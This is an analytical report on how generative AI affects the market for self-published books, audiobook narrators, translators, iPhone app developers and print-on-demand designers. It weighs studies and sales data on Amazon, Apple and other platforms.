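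Amazon disputes the tripling. It told Kashmir Hill of The New York Times that its internal figures did not show that much growth, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). Other counts are mixed. The number of ISBNs, the identifiers publishers register for their books, fell between 2023 and 2024, but many Kindle authors never get one. In 2025 the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 38.7% to more than 3.5 million.

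Amazon's search covers only books still on sale, so it would overstate the growth if authors had withdrawn many older titles. But then the count for 2020 should be well below the count for early 2022, and it isn't. If Amazon is still right, the result is worse for authors who write without AI. For example, if releases had only doubled, to 200,000 a month, and 60% contained AI text, 80,000 would be without it, down from 100,000 in 2022.

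### Few people read most of the AI books

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to estimate how many people had read a book. Ratings follow sales fairly closely once a book has been out for some months. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they projected each book's total to six years after release. By that measure, AI books had 61% fewer readers than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and cost about half as much.

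Most of the gap in use between AI books and other books comes from which authors use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book since 2008 in eight narrow subjects, such as world history and novels about women detectives, and followed individual authors. More than 40% of the recent books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors who had started earlier. Among those earlier authors, the successful ones used AI least. In 2023, AI books drew 89% less use than other books, but when the same author wrote both kinds, the gap was about 35%. Both gaps had narrowed by 2025.

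Authors who were publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. Reimers and Waldfogel add in the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), that these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable. But on the image sites, established artists uploaded between 10% and 40% less. The stable output is good evidence that authors did not give up, but weak evidence about their earnings, since an author can keep publishing two novels a year while earning less from them.

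### Revenue per book

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a daily record of Amazon e-book sales, prices and rankings up to June 2026, provided by one of the five largest publishers. They selected 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, leaving out titles that hardly ever sold. They then ran the full text of each book through Pangram's AI-text detector, chapter by chapter.

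They sorted the books by the share of passages that the detector flagged. To compare old and new books fairly, they counted each book's sales from any pre-orders to 90 days after release:

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

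The books in the bottom row sold poorly on average, but their share of all quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. A few sold very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon took its share.

Among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of the eight genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution. Weak AI titles can't have lowered this average directly, because it excludes them. The exception was the group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text appeared later and less often in that group than in the others, which fits the dilution explanation.

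Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, repeats a more dramatic comparison from the same study. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average title earned less than half as much. This comparison exaggerates AI's effect because the data contain no books from before 2023. The first quarter therefore includes only new titles, while the last includes titles from thirteen quarters. Novels tend to sell best when new, so the average would have fallen as the collection aged even if nobody had used AI.

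The comparison of 2023 and 2025 releases avoids this problem but doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Revenue per book rose for 2024 releases, including those without AI, even though AI books were already spreading. Some other factor was therefore affecting the market, and its effect could have reversed in 2025. The fantasy result is reassuring, but it covers only one genre. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational.

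A change in who writes without AI is a less likely explanation. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weak authors switch to AI, which should raise the average earnings of those who remain.

### How both findings can be true

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI books made readers slightly better off and did not displace established authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI books cut authors' earnings. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measures output and readers' benefit and the second measures revenue. The studies also differ in coverage, as Reimers and Waldfogel include the non-fiction categories where AI spread fastest and their release data end in 2025.

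Reimers and Waldfogel's calculation of readers' benefit also implies some loss for other authors, although they don't report it. They use a model of how people choose books to estimate consumer surplus with and without the AI books. The model requires a number between 0 and 1 for how readily readers swap one new book for another. Near 0, most readers of an AI book would otherwise have read no new book, while near 1 most would have read somebody else's.

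Their results imply that AI books received about 12% of all the use of books released in 2025. With this share, the model gives approximately the following figures, where 100 is the total use of new books if there were no AI books:

| Substitution between books | Rise in consumer surplus | Use of books without AI | Use of AI books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | 9.8% | 97 | 13 |
| Main estimate (0.443) | 7.2% | 95 | 13 |
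| High (0.75) | 3.2% | 91 | 12 |

In the model, other books lose between 3% and 9% of their readers to AI books, and around 5% in the main case. Reimers and Waldfogel saw no clear drop in the use of books without AI, but a 5% loss would be hard to see in their monthly averages. Heavily AI-written novels took 20% of sales by mid-2026. If AI books took the same share of use, the loss in the main case would be about 9%. The model assumes this displacement rather than measuring it, because the substitution figure comes from Reimers and Waldfogel's earlier research on book buying, before AI books existed.

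These losses are well below the 28% that Goldberg and Lam estimated for images made without AI. Readers may be more loyal to an author than picture buyers are to a photographer, and AI wrote novels less well than it made pictures. The best-selling AI novels may be closer substitutes for human-written novels than most AI novels are. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that rare phrases that also appear in a handful of existing books made up 45% of the words in the top 50 novels with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the top 50 without any. This overlap doesn't show that a novel was copied from any particular book, but it matters in lawsuits over AI training, where authors argue that dilution harms their market.

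### The shrinking benefit to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of what readers gained has fallen a great deal since the paper first appeared:

| Version | What it compares | Rise in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | All books from 2023–2025 with all books from 2020–2022 | 21%, or 53% if output stayed at triple the old rate |
| Summary of May 1, 2026 | The same | About 5%, or about 10% at triple the old rate |
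| May 2026 revision | Each year's books with and without the AI titles | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |
| Latest | – | "Only modestly" |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel had not yet run the AI detector. They compared books from before and after chatbots arrived and attributed the whole difference to AI, so their estimates included the effects of any other change in the market. They also found that readers would have been 13% worse off if the number of releases had stayed the same, because the average book was poorer. The summary, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), repeats the 13% figure but gives far smaller gains for the same comparison, without explaining why.

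The May revision addresses a narrower and better question, because it removes only the books in which the detector found AI. A 7% gain from a tripling of releases is small. In a typical category and month, the extra books did not improve the 200 most-read titles. Readers gained instead from having more moderately popular books.

### Kindle Unlimited's shared fund

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, costs about $12 a month in the United States and includes roughly half of recent e-books. Amazon divides a monthly fund among authors according to how many pages of their books subscribers read, rather than paying a royalty for each loan.

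When authors are paid from a fixed fund according to pages read, AI books can reduce other authors' income without taking any of their readers. In a hypothetical month with a fund of $1 million and 200 million pages read, each page earns half a cent, and an author whose 300-page novel is read in full by 1,000 people earns $1,500. If AI books add 20 million pages of reading and take no readers from other books, the rate falls to about 0.45 cents and she earns $1,364. Other authors' combined income falls by the same proportion, about 9%. If those 20 million pages had instead been taken from existing books, the rate would have stayed at half a cent and the other authors' combined income would have fallen by 10%.

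AI books that attract only new readers don't reduce other authors' income from ordinary sales, but they do reduce what those authors earn from a shared fund unless Amazon enlarges it. In the example, an extra $100,000 would restore the old rate. Neither study includes what Amazon actually paid per page.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI led books with substantial AI text in share of sales, but the lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. This is consistent with subscribers being more willing to try an unknown book that costs nothing extra, but the test compares only a few genres that differ in many other ways. The data also do not separate borrowed books from purchases, so they can't show whether the Kindle Unlimited fund itself cost authors money.

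### Upload limits and missing labels

Amazon has tightened its limits on self-publishers but still lets them publish quickly. It limited them to three new titles a day in 2023 and ten a week in 2025. Since September 21, 2026, the limit has been two a week in each format, according to Holloway (2026) in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*. Amazon said only that it wanted a good experience for authors, but Holloway has little doubt that AI titles prompted the change. Kobo, a rival e-book shop, rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload.

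The new limit of two e-books a week will stop the most extreme cases. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale and aimed for ten new ones a week, although some have never sold a copy. But the limit still allows 104 e-books a year. Most of the prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data published dozens a year, so they could continue at the same rate.

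Such authors matter more commercially than the extreme cases. In their January paper, Reimers and Waldfogel mention an author whose 456 titles had collected 37 ratings in total. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, the author name that earned the most from AI-heavy novels made $1.7 million from eight of them.

Shoppers mostly can't tell which books contain AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated their text, images or translation, even if they edited the result heavily, but it doesn't pass this information on to buyers. None of the 14,419 novels had a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the lack of disclosure helps AI books, because some readers would avoid them if they knew, but they have no data to test this.

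Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that as AI books collect clicks and sales, Amazon's system shows them more often in search results, and a little-known author's book may drop out of the list of related titles. Amazon replied that it removes books that break its content guidelines, whether or not AI wrote them.

### Virtual voice and the narrators

Amazon does label the output of its own AI. Its synthetic narration service, virtual voice, produces an audiobook within minutes, and the product page has a notice that a computer reads it. According to Amazon's *Learn more about audiobooks with virtual voice*, authors choose from 80 voices in English, Spanish, French and Italian, can use a different voice for each chapter, and listen to and correct the narration before publication. The service is still a test version for the American market.

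When a listener buys an $8 audiobook, the author gets 40%, or $3.20, and Amazon keeps $4.80. If the e-book is in KDP Select, the programme through which self-published books enter Kindle Unlimited, Amazon also puts the audiobook into Audible Plus, a catalogue for subscribers to its audiobook service. Amazon pays for that listening from a separate fund, so synthetic audiobooks do not reduce what other authors earn per page in Kindle Unlimited.

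The alternative is ACX, Amazon's online exchange where authors find human narrators. An author there can pay a narrator a fee for each finished hour of audio, or pay nothing in advance and give the narrator half of the royalties. Narrators' fees vary widely. Suppose one charges $200 an hour for a novel of 90,000 words, which takes about ten hours to read aloud. If every version sells at $8 with the same 40% royalty, the author earns:

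| Copies sold | Virtual voice | Narrator paid by the hour | Narrator paid by royalty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $160 | −$1,840 | $80 |
| 625 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2,000 | $6,400 | $4,400 | $3,200 |

The table overstates the synthetic voice's advantage, because a good narrator would probably sell more copies at a higher price and ACX's royalty terms differ from the simplified 40% used here. It still shows that the most exposed narrators are those who work for a share of the royalties. They used to be the only option for an author who couldn't spend $2,000. Virtual voice also costs nothing in advance, but it doesn't require an audition and leaves the author with twice as much from each sale.

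### Would these audiobooks have existed anyway?

Few self-published books had an audiobook before virtual voice, probably because most sold too few copies to cover a narrator's fee. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in January that the 100th most-read e-book among a month's releases in a category typically sells 686 copies within five years, and the 1,000th sells 57, counting Kindle Unlimited loans. Before the AI boom, a category had about 3,300 releases a month, so the 1,000th book was in the top third. If an audiobook sold as many copies as the e-book, the 100th book's author would barely recover a $2,000 narration fee, and the 1,000th book's author would lose nearly all of it. A narrator who took a share of royalties instead of a fee could expect about $90 from the 1,000th book for several days' work.

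Narrators could lose a lot of work even if most synthetic audiobooks displaced nobody. If 97% of 100,000 synthetic audiobooks would never have had a human narrator, narrators would still lose the other 3,000 jobs, worth $6 million at $2,000 each. That could be a serious loss for a small profession, and it would fall mostly on beginners and people who record mid-selling books.

Audiobooks that would not exist without AI narration can also draw listeners away from those recorded by people. A subscriber who spends ten hours on an AI-narrated novel has less time for one read by a person. This is another case of dilution, and it would affect even narrators who never lost a commission to the software.

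Amazon does not seem to have published how many audiobooks used virtual voice in 2025 or 2026, how many narrators authors hired through ACX in those years, or what those narrators earned. Without these data, it is unclear whether the tool is replacing narrators. Comparing the number of ACX contracts before and after authors gained access to the tool, split into fee and royalty-share contracts, would help answer this. If the tool replaces narrators, royalty-share contracts should have fallen first.

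### Kindle Translate

Amazon opened a test version of Kindle Translate to some self-publishing authors in November 2025. The author chooses an e-book and a language, Amazon's software translates the text, and the author can review the translation before setting a price. An author who can't read the new language has to rely on Amazon's automatic checks. At launch the service was free and translated between English and Spanish and from German into English. Amazon labels these editions and pays authors the usual e-book royalty on them.

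A human translation costs much more than a narration. At an assumed ten cents a word, translating a 90,000-word novel would cost $9,000. A $5 e-book at Amazon's 70% royalty earns the author $3.50, so she would need to sell about 2,570 copies abroad to recover the cost. Very few self-published authors could count on that, so the case that AI-translated editions would not otherwise exist is even stronger than it is for audiobooks. Most professional literary translators work for publishing houses, and their jobs depend much more on whether those houses use AI than on Kindle Translate.

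Kindle Translate may threaten authors who write in the target language more than it threatens translators. A Spanish romance novelist used to compete with the English-language books that a publisher thought worth translating. She could now also compete with the far larger number of self-published English romances, sold in translation at prices that don't have to cover a translator's fee. As with narration, Amazon doesn't seem to have released figures on how many translations it has made, and translators' incomes from Amazon work are unknown.

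### Why Amazon leaves the writing to others

Amazon's help pages for self-publishers list test versions of tools for narration and translation, but no tool that writes books. Amazon could in principle gain from writing books itself. It keeps about $1.50 of a $5 e-book with a 70% royalty, and it would keep the whole price, less the cost of computing, if its own software had written the book.

Amazon has reasons not to generate its own novels. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person decided enough of the expression, so competitors could legally copy a novel that Amazon had produced from a prompt. Nobody knows which novels will sell, and independent authors already test hundreds of thousands of titles a month, for which Amazon pays nothing until somebody reads one. Amazon collects its share of the successful ones, including those that AI wrote. Shoppers and critics mostly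 blame the authors for bad books, though one reviewer whom Krass quotes blamed Amazon for selling them without a warning.

Some readers now use AI to write fiction for themselves, according to a study of 500,000 prompts that Holloway's podcast discussed in September 2026. When a reader does this instead of buying a novel, the author loses her royalty and Amazon loses its $1.50.

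## Are Apple and Google absorbing the work of app developers?

Apple and Google run the two main app stores and also write software for the phones that use them. When Apple adds a function that iPhone owners used to get from an independent app, it usually offers the function for free to make the phone more attractive. Generative AI makes such functions quicker to add and lets phones generate small programs for their owners. But independent developers use AI too, and in early 2026 they released almost twice as many new iPhone apps as a year before. Some developers may be losing more customers to one another than to Apple.

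### How sherlocking got its name

Developers call it sherlocking when Apple builds an independent app's function into its operating system. In November 2001 Karelia Software released Watson, a Mac program that showed information from websites in ordinary Mac windows. Apple already had a search tool called Sherlock, and the version it released in 2002 worked much like Watson. Watson's supporters accused Apple of copying the program without permission or payment. Apple said the new version was a natural development of the old one.

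App developers rarely complain so openly. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, as saying that they fear losing their place in the store, and that an app often switches to another service or goes out of business after Apple copies its features. Leyden found no clear rise in the number of apps leaving the App Store in the nine months after Apple entered their market. Both could be right, because a developer can leave an abandoned app in the store at little cost.

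Apple can release its version as a separate app or build it into iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Leyden's 23 cases include 14 separate apps and nine built-in functions, and developers reacted much more strongly to the built-in ones. The average price of competing apps rose by $1.17 after Apple built a function into iOS, but by only 15 cents after it released a separate app. Most of the increase came from free apps that began to charge. A built-in function reaches every user who updates the phone, and nobody can delete it, so a developer is unlikely to keep users who want a free app and may do better by charging the rest. Leyden's data don't include sales, so they can't show whether the developers who began to charge earned more or less.

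### What iOS 27 can do

Apple (2026) announced the AI functions of iOS 27 on June 8. Nearly all of them are built in. *Apple now accepting App Store submissions built for iOS 27* (Mendes, 2026) gives September 14 as the release date.

Apple (2026) describes a feature that splits restaurant bills. A diner photographs the receipt, the phone lists the dishes, and each friend taps what they ate. The phone adds their share of the tax and tip, and they pay through Apple Cash, Apple's service for sending money between phones. Splid, an app by the independent developer Nicolas Jersch, also works out who owes what in a group. It is free to download, and the App Store's *Splid* page listed upgrades at $2.99 and $3.99 in 2024.

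Apple's new bill-splitting feature seems to threaten Splid less than Cupertino Lens' *Everything Apple Sherlocked at WWDC 2026* suggests by listing it first among the victims. Apple's version works only in the United States and on recent devices. Splid works offline and handles more than 150 currencies, so friends sharing costs on a trip through Spain would still need it or something like it. American payment apps face a greater threat, and The Next Web's *Apple is building a bill-splitting feature that photographs receipts* names Splitwise, Venmo and Cash App as the targets. Apple's feature also depends on Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, which it planned to release as a test version later in 2026, so the feature has had little time to take anyone's customers.

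Apple doesn't charge for bill splitting, but benefits by making its phone more useful. If Jersch pays the 15% commission that Apple offers small developers, Apple loses about 60 cents whenever somebody uses its version instead of buying Splid's $3.99 upgrade.

Apple's Image Playground can now make photorealistic pictures. Apple limits how many a user can make each day, but most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, raise the limit. Apple therefore sells image generation as part of a subscription, in competition with independent image apps. For stock photographers, Image Playground is another competitor from outside the marketplaces where they sell.

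iOS 27 also suggests corrections to spelling and grammar as people type, both in Apple's own apps and in most independent ones. Siri can draft and revise text almost anywhere that people type, according to TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* (2026). Grammarly, a writing assistant, had to persuade iPhone owners to install a replacement keyboard to offer them that kind of help.

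Apple's versions often do less than the independent apps they resemble. Cupertino Lens gives several examples:

| iOS 27 function | Independent app | What Apple's version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Split a bill | Splid | Other countries and currencies |
| Rate a photographed meal | MyFitnessPal | A calorie count and a saved record |
| Automate tasks from a description | IFTTT | Many links to services outside Apple |
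| Answer questions and draft text | ChatGPT | Skill at long or difficult tasks |

These gaps matter most to people who use an app every day. Somebody who splits one bill a month probably won't notice them, so a developer would first lose casual users. Many of these users have never paid, but they help the business by recommending the app, and some later buy the upgrade.

### Extensions that users describe

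Users of iOS 27 can describe an extension, a small program that adds something to web pages, and have Apple's Safari browser write it. Apple's example is a button for saving and rating recipes the user has tried. A function called Describe a Shortcut does the same for automated routines, such as setting the alarm each evening based on the next day's first appointment.

This goes further than sherlocking, because Apple doesn't need to know that anyone wants to rate recipes. A small market therefore no longer protects a developer who sells an extension to a few hundred enthusiasts, much as it no longer protects photographers of obscure subjects. But the version the enthusiasts make for themselves may be crude, and they have to think of asking for it.

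### Google and Android

Google has added similar functions to Android, in some cases much earlier. PhoneArena's *Eight years after it is introduced for Android* reports that Android's bill-splitting tool came eight years before Apple's. Google released an image generator called Pixel Studio with its Pixel 9 phones in 2024. Since 2025, its Gemini assistant has offered Canvas, which writes a small web app from a description and runs it beside the chat. Google also contributed to iOS 27 by helping Apple build its latest models.

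Splitwise and Venmo have evidently survived Google's bill-splitting tool, since The Next Web still treats them as the leading competitors. That is mildly reassuring for developers, although Google's tool may have been less convenient than one that reads the receipt. Public sales figures for Android apps before and after Google added a competing AI function don't seem to exist. Earlier studies found that developers held back when Google threatened to enter an app category but released more major updates after Google Photos arrived, so they don't give a reliable forecast either.

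### How much money is exposed

The best revenue figures concern an earlier release. Nelson (2024), in *Investigating the Apps (That Could Be) Made Redundant by iOS 18*, added up the past year's earnings of apps whose main function Apple was about to reproduce. Nelson works for Appfigures, a company that estimates app sales. Customers had spent about $393 million on these apps, of which developers kept $275 million after commission. In this table, the figures for trail apps come from Nelson's percentages, and password managers are what remains:

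| Type of app | Customer spending | Downloads | Does Apple's version use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking and running trails | $307m | 23m | No |
| Grammar | $36m | 9m | Yes |
| Maths solvers | $23m | 10m | Yes |
| Password managers | $21m | 5m | No |
| Emoji makers | $7m | 11m | Yes |

The three types of app that faced competition from Apple's AI had about half of the downloads but only a sixth of the spending. The biggest threat came from non-AI software that shows trail maps.

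These figures measure exposure, not losses. Nelson wrote three months before iOS 18 came out and expected Apple's versions to be less complete than the independent ones, though he thought grammar and emoji apps would suffer. Forecasts like this can be mistaken for results. Appfigures' *iOS 17 Sherlocks an Entire Category* has "Erasing Millions in Revenue" in its title, but it leaves open whether the sticker apps it discusses would adapt or disappear. A proper test would compare earnings for the same type of app on iPhones and Android phones before and after Apple's release, but no such test seems to exist for an AI function.

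### A surge of new apps

The number of new iPhone apps fell for most of a decade and then shot up. Sensor Tower and Appfigures both track the App Store from outside, and they count differently:

| | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 peak | 890,000 | Over 1 million |
| Lowest year | About 420,000 (2022) | 424,000 (2023) |
| 2025 | Almost 600,000 (up 30%) | 557,000 (up 24%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 (up 84%) | Up 60% |
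| First half of 2026 | Almost 560,000 | – |

The Information published Sensor Tower's first-quarter figure, and TechSpot (2026) published the half-year figure. Together they imply about 320,000 new apps in the second quarter, over a third more than in the first. TechSpot expected 2026 to pass a million new apps and break the record, but Appfigures' count puts the previous record above a million.

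Reports of the surge often confuse new apps with submissions. Apple said at its June conference that developers submit over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). In the spring Apple was processing more than 200,000 submissions a week (9to5Mac, *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*), but Sensor Tower's first-quarter count works out at only 18,000 new apps a week. Roughly ten in eleven submissions must therefore have been updates to existing apps, repeat attempts or apps that Apple rejected.

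AI coding tools are the obvious cause of the surge, which grew as tools such as Claude Code and Codex spread, and people who can't program now publish apps. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* gives two other reasons for the 2025 surge: small developers had learned to find users through TikTok, and subscriptions had made small apps profitable. It also reports a very different pattern on Google Play, Android's main store. If AI tools were the whole explanation, Google Play should have had a similar surge, unless Google's own rules held it back.

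TechSpot describes most of the new apps as poor, with many clones of established apps, but MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports no real drop in quality by the spring. The MacStories assessment is based on pitches that its editor receives from developers. Developers who write to journalists have probably put more work into their apps than most, so this sample makes the new apps look better than they are overall.

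### Are developers' earnings falling?

Downloads rose only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Sensor Tower. With more apps sharing those downloads, the average app is almost certainly getting fewer, just as the average Kindle book gets fewer readers. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported in July that users were tiring of sorting through low-effort apps.

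Growth in the number of new apps doesn't necessarily mean that established developers are losing much. In an invented example, new apps' share of downloads rises from 4% to 8% in a year as their number doubles. If total downloads rise from 100 to 102, downloads of older apps fall from 96 to about 94, a loss of about 2%. The loss would be smaller if most of the new apps find no users, and much larger in a category such as habit trackers, where apps are easy to clone.

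*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. The study also followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. As they moved from simple autocomplete to AI agents, the changes they made to their code rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do, which holds up the rest. Quartz notes that agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the effect may not have shown up yet.

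Downloads and usage do not measure developers' income. Most money in the App Store goes to a small number of apps. Appfigures' *Apple's WWDC Rap Was More Than a Playlist* estimated that 95 apps mentioned or shown in an Apple promotional song earned $3.7 billion in a year, an average of about $39 million each, or 665 times as much as the typical app. A small developer could lose half of her income without visibly changing the store's total.

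Economists at the consulting firm Analysis Group calculate the $1.4 trillion total in a study for Apple, which announces the result each year shortly before its developer conference. Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion* (2026) says that developers paid no commission on more than 90% of that sum in 2025. PPC Land (2026) points out that the total is a composite of all the economic activity that flows through apps, not revenue, so an $80 grocery order in a supermarket's app counts as the full $80.

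Physical goods and services made up $1.1 trillion of the sales. Advertising inside apps brought in $151 billion, and digital goods, which include games, business software and video streaming, $149 billion. Those last two amounts would include the income of independent developers along with that of the largest games and streaming companies. Apple's announcement doesn't break sales down by developer size, so the study can't show whether small developers earn less than they did.

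The announcement does show that AI is changing which top apps grow. More than 40 of the top 100 offered consumers AI features in 2025, and their billings grew four times as much as the others'. Very few companies may account for some of this growth. Apple collected almost $900 million in fees from generative AI apps that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Made Nearly $900 Million From Generative AI Apps Last Year* (2026), and about three-quarters of it came from ChatGPT.

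### Apple blocks the apps that make apps

Replit, Vibecode and Anything are iPhone apps that use AI to write an app from a user's description, a practice known as vibe coding. By March 2026 Apple was blocking updates to all three, and had been blocking Anything's since December. It relied on developer guideline 2.5.2, which bars apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features in themselves or in other apps. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, if the user can see and edit all the code.

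The rule is older than AI coding tools and has a sensible purpose. Apple has a person review every submission, and that review means little if the app can turn into something else the next day, as an app that writes and runs new programs does. Apple told MacRumors that it has no rules specifically against vibe coding and that its guidelines protect users' safety (*Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, 2026).

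Apple wanted Replit to show the finished program in an outside web browser instead of inside the Replit app. No reviewer sees the code there either, but the change makes some difference to security. A developer can let a web page inside an app use permissions the user has already given the app, such as camera access, whereas a browser asks the user again. Replit released its first update in four months in mid-May, according to Gadget Hacks' *Replit iPhone App Update Arrives After 4-Month App Store Review Issue*, but did not disclose what had changed. The app had meanwhile slipped from first to third among free developer tools.

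Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the vibe coding app Anything, offered to move previews to the browser, but Apple rejected the update and removed the app on March 26, according to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026). Apple later restored the app, then removed it again and told the company not to market it as an app maker. Vibecode was still waiting for approval in the spring. Apple's reviewers had indicated that they would probably approve its updates if it stopped making software for Apple devices.

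The Decoder sees this as a move against potential competition. A person who makes her own habit tracker doesn't buy one, so Apple loses the commission. Vibe coding apps also compete with Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps, which now includes AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The security argument doesn't explain why Apple would object to the word "app maker" in Anything's marketing. It also doesn't easily explain the condition for Vibecode, since Apple reviews any app that a Vibecode user submits to the store.

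Some evidence also supports Apple. Lovable, a similar tool designed from the start to run the apps it makes in a browser, reached the iPhone without such delays, and Apple took no action against another tool, v0. These tools also bring Apple business. Anything's users had published thousands of apps in the App Store, and Apple takes a commission on their sales there. Apple most likely began with a real security rule and then applied it more strictly to products that threatened its store.

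Apple has kept tightening its review rules since the summer. On October 16 it acted against apps that use AI to undress people in photographs and against developers who deceive its reviewers (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Guideline 2.5.2 is meant to limit such deception, so Apple did not invent the concern to keep out competitors.

Yet Describe an Extension does something close to what Apple stopped Replit from doing. Safari writes new code on request and runs it on the user's device without prior review. Guideline 2.5.2 covers only what developers submit to the store. Apple can reply that it controls what a Safari extension can access more tightly than it can control code running inside another developer's app. But a developer who offered the same convenience in an iPhone app would risk being unable to update it for months.

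## Does AI let online retailers bypass independent merchants?

AI on an iPhone can now write a small program for the phone's owner, but no AI tool can make a physical product such as a raincoat. Someone must still cut and sew the cloth, then store and deliver the coat. AI can do other parts of a merchant's work, such as designing the coat, writing its listing and choosing which shoppers see it. A retailer that controls those parts may stop needing some merchants, or may keep them as suppliers who never deal with the customer.

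### T-shirts without a designer

Printed T-shirts are the physical goods most like stock images, because a machine can print any picture on a blank shirt after the customer pays. Amazon has sold shirts this way since 2015 through the service it now calls Merch on Demand. Designers upload pictures, Amazon prints and delivers the shirts, and the designers receive a royalty on each sale.

On June 8, 2026, Amazon opened the service to American shoppers who have no design of their own. They describe an idea to Amazon's AI assistant, which draws it within seconds, and can then order it on a shirt, hoodie, tumbler or water bottle. They can also share a link, for example so that relatives can order the same reunion shirt. These sales involve no seller account and no royalty (PPC Land, 2026). Amazon already did the printing, and it now supplies the design too.

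The table below shows what Amazon saves if it charges $19.99 for every shirt. The royalties come from Merch Titans' *Amazon Merch Royalty Calculator*, and the $8.21 production cost comes from *Amazon Merch on Demand 2026* (Arishekar N and Forrest, 2026).

| Who designs the shirt | Designer's royalty | Left for Amazon after production |
|---|---|---|
| Designer on the standard rate | $4.88 | $6.90 |
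| Designer on the new default rate | $2.44 | $9.34 |
| Customer, using Amazon's AI | $0 | $11.78 |

Amazon also has to pay for delivery and for generating the picture, which probably costs a few cents.

Amazon introduced the lower default rate on June 1, a week before the AI feature. To keep the standard rate, designers now need at least ten sales a month, with at least 15% of their sales coming from outside Amazon's ordinary search and recommendations. MyDesigns' *Amazon Merch Royalty Changes in 2026* explains that Amazon recalculates eligibility every month from the previous two months' sales. Designers who depend on Amazon's own shoppers lost half their royalty, whether or not any customer generates a shirt with AI. Arishekar N and Forrest put the old royalty at about $5.78, which would make the cut even larger. All three sources are companies that sell services to designers, so they have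 some interest in making the change sound urgent.

Sales made through Amazon's own advertisements count towards the 15%, according to Arishekar N and Forrest. A designer who sells 100 shirts a month earns $244 at the default rate. If 15 of those sales come through advertisements, she earns $488, so she could spend up to $244 on advertising, or about $16 per advertised sale, without being worse off. Some designers may therefore buy advertisements from Amazon to get their old royalty rate back.

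The AI feature mostly threatens sellers of personalised goods. A customer who wants her dog drawn as an astronaut might previously have paid an Etsy seller to do it or used a printing site such as Zazzle. A designer whose joke shirts appear in Amazon's search results faces less of a threat, because customers' AI designs do not appear there, and many people buy such a shirt only because they came across the joke. There don't seem to be public sales figures for the customer-designed shirts, so it is unclear whether they have taken many sales from anyone.

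### Clothing chains and Etsy

Shein, a fast-fashion retailer, was testing large numbers of designs before image generators became good. It orders about 100 to 200 pieces of each new style and reorders the styles that sell. Image generators can produce more designs, but factories still have to sew each batch. In 2023 three independent designers sued Shein in California, accusing it of using software to find popular designs and copy them. If the accusation is right, designers were losing work to automated copying before generative AI played much of a role.

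Walmart uses generative AI to design clothes for its own brands. In 2025 it said that its Trend-to-Product tool could shorten the process by up to 18 weeks. This could let Walmart follow a trend while independent brands are still selling clothes in that style. But Walmart still has to order each design in quantity and risk not selling it, which also limited Amazon's own brands. Neither Shein nor Walmart appears to publish separate sales for AI-designed clothes, so outsiders cannot tell whether those clothes displaced independent labels.

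Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, doesn't make products itself, and its sellers complain mainly about other sellers. *To koniec Etsy?* (2026), Benchmark.pl's summary of a WIRED report, describes sellers who say that their orders have fallen and that others have copied their work, while AI-made and mass-produced listings multiply. These complaints are anecdotes, and a fall in orders can have many causes. Nobody seems to have measured displacement on Etsy as Goldberg and Lam did on the stock library.

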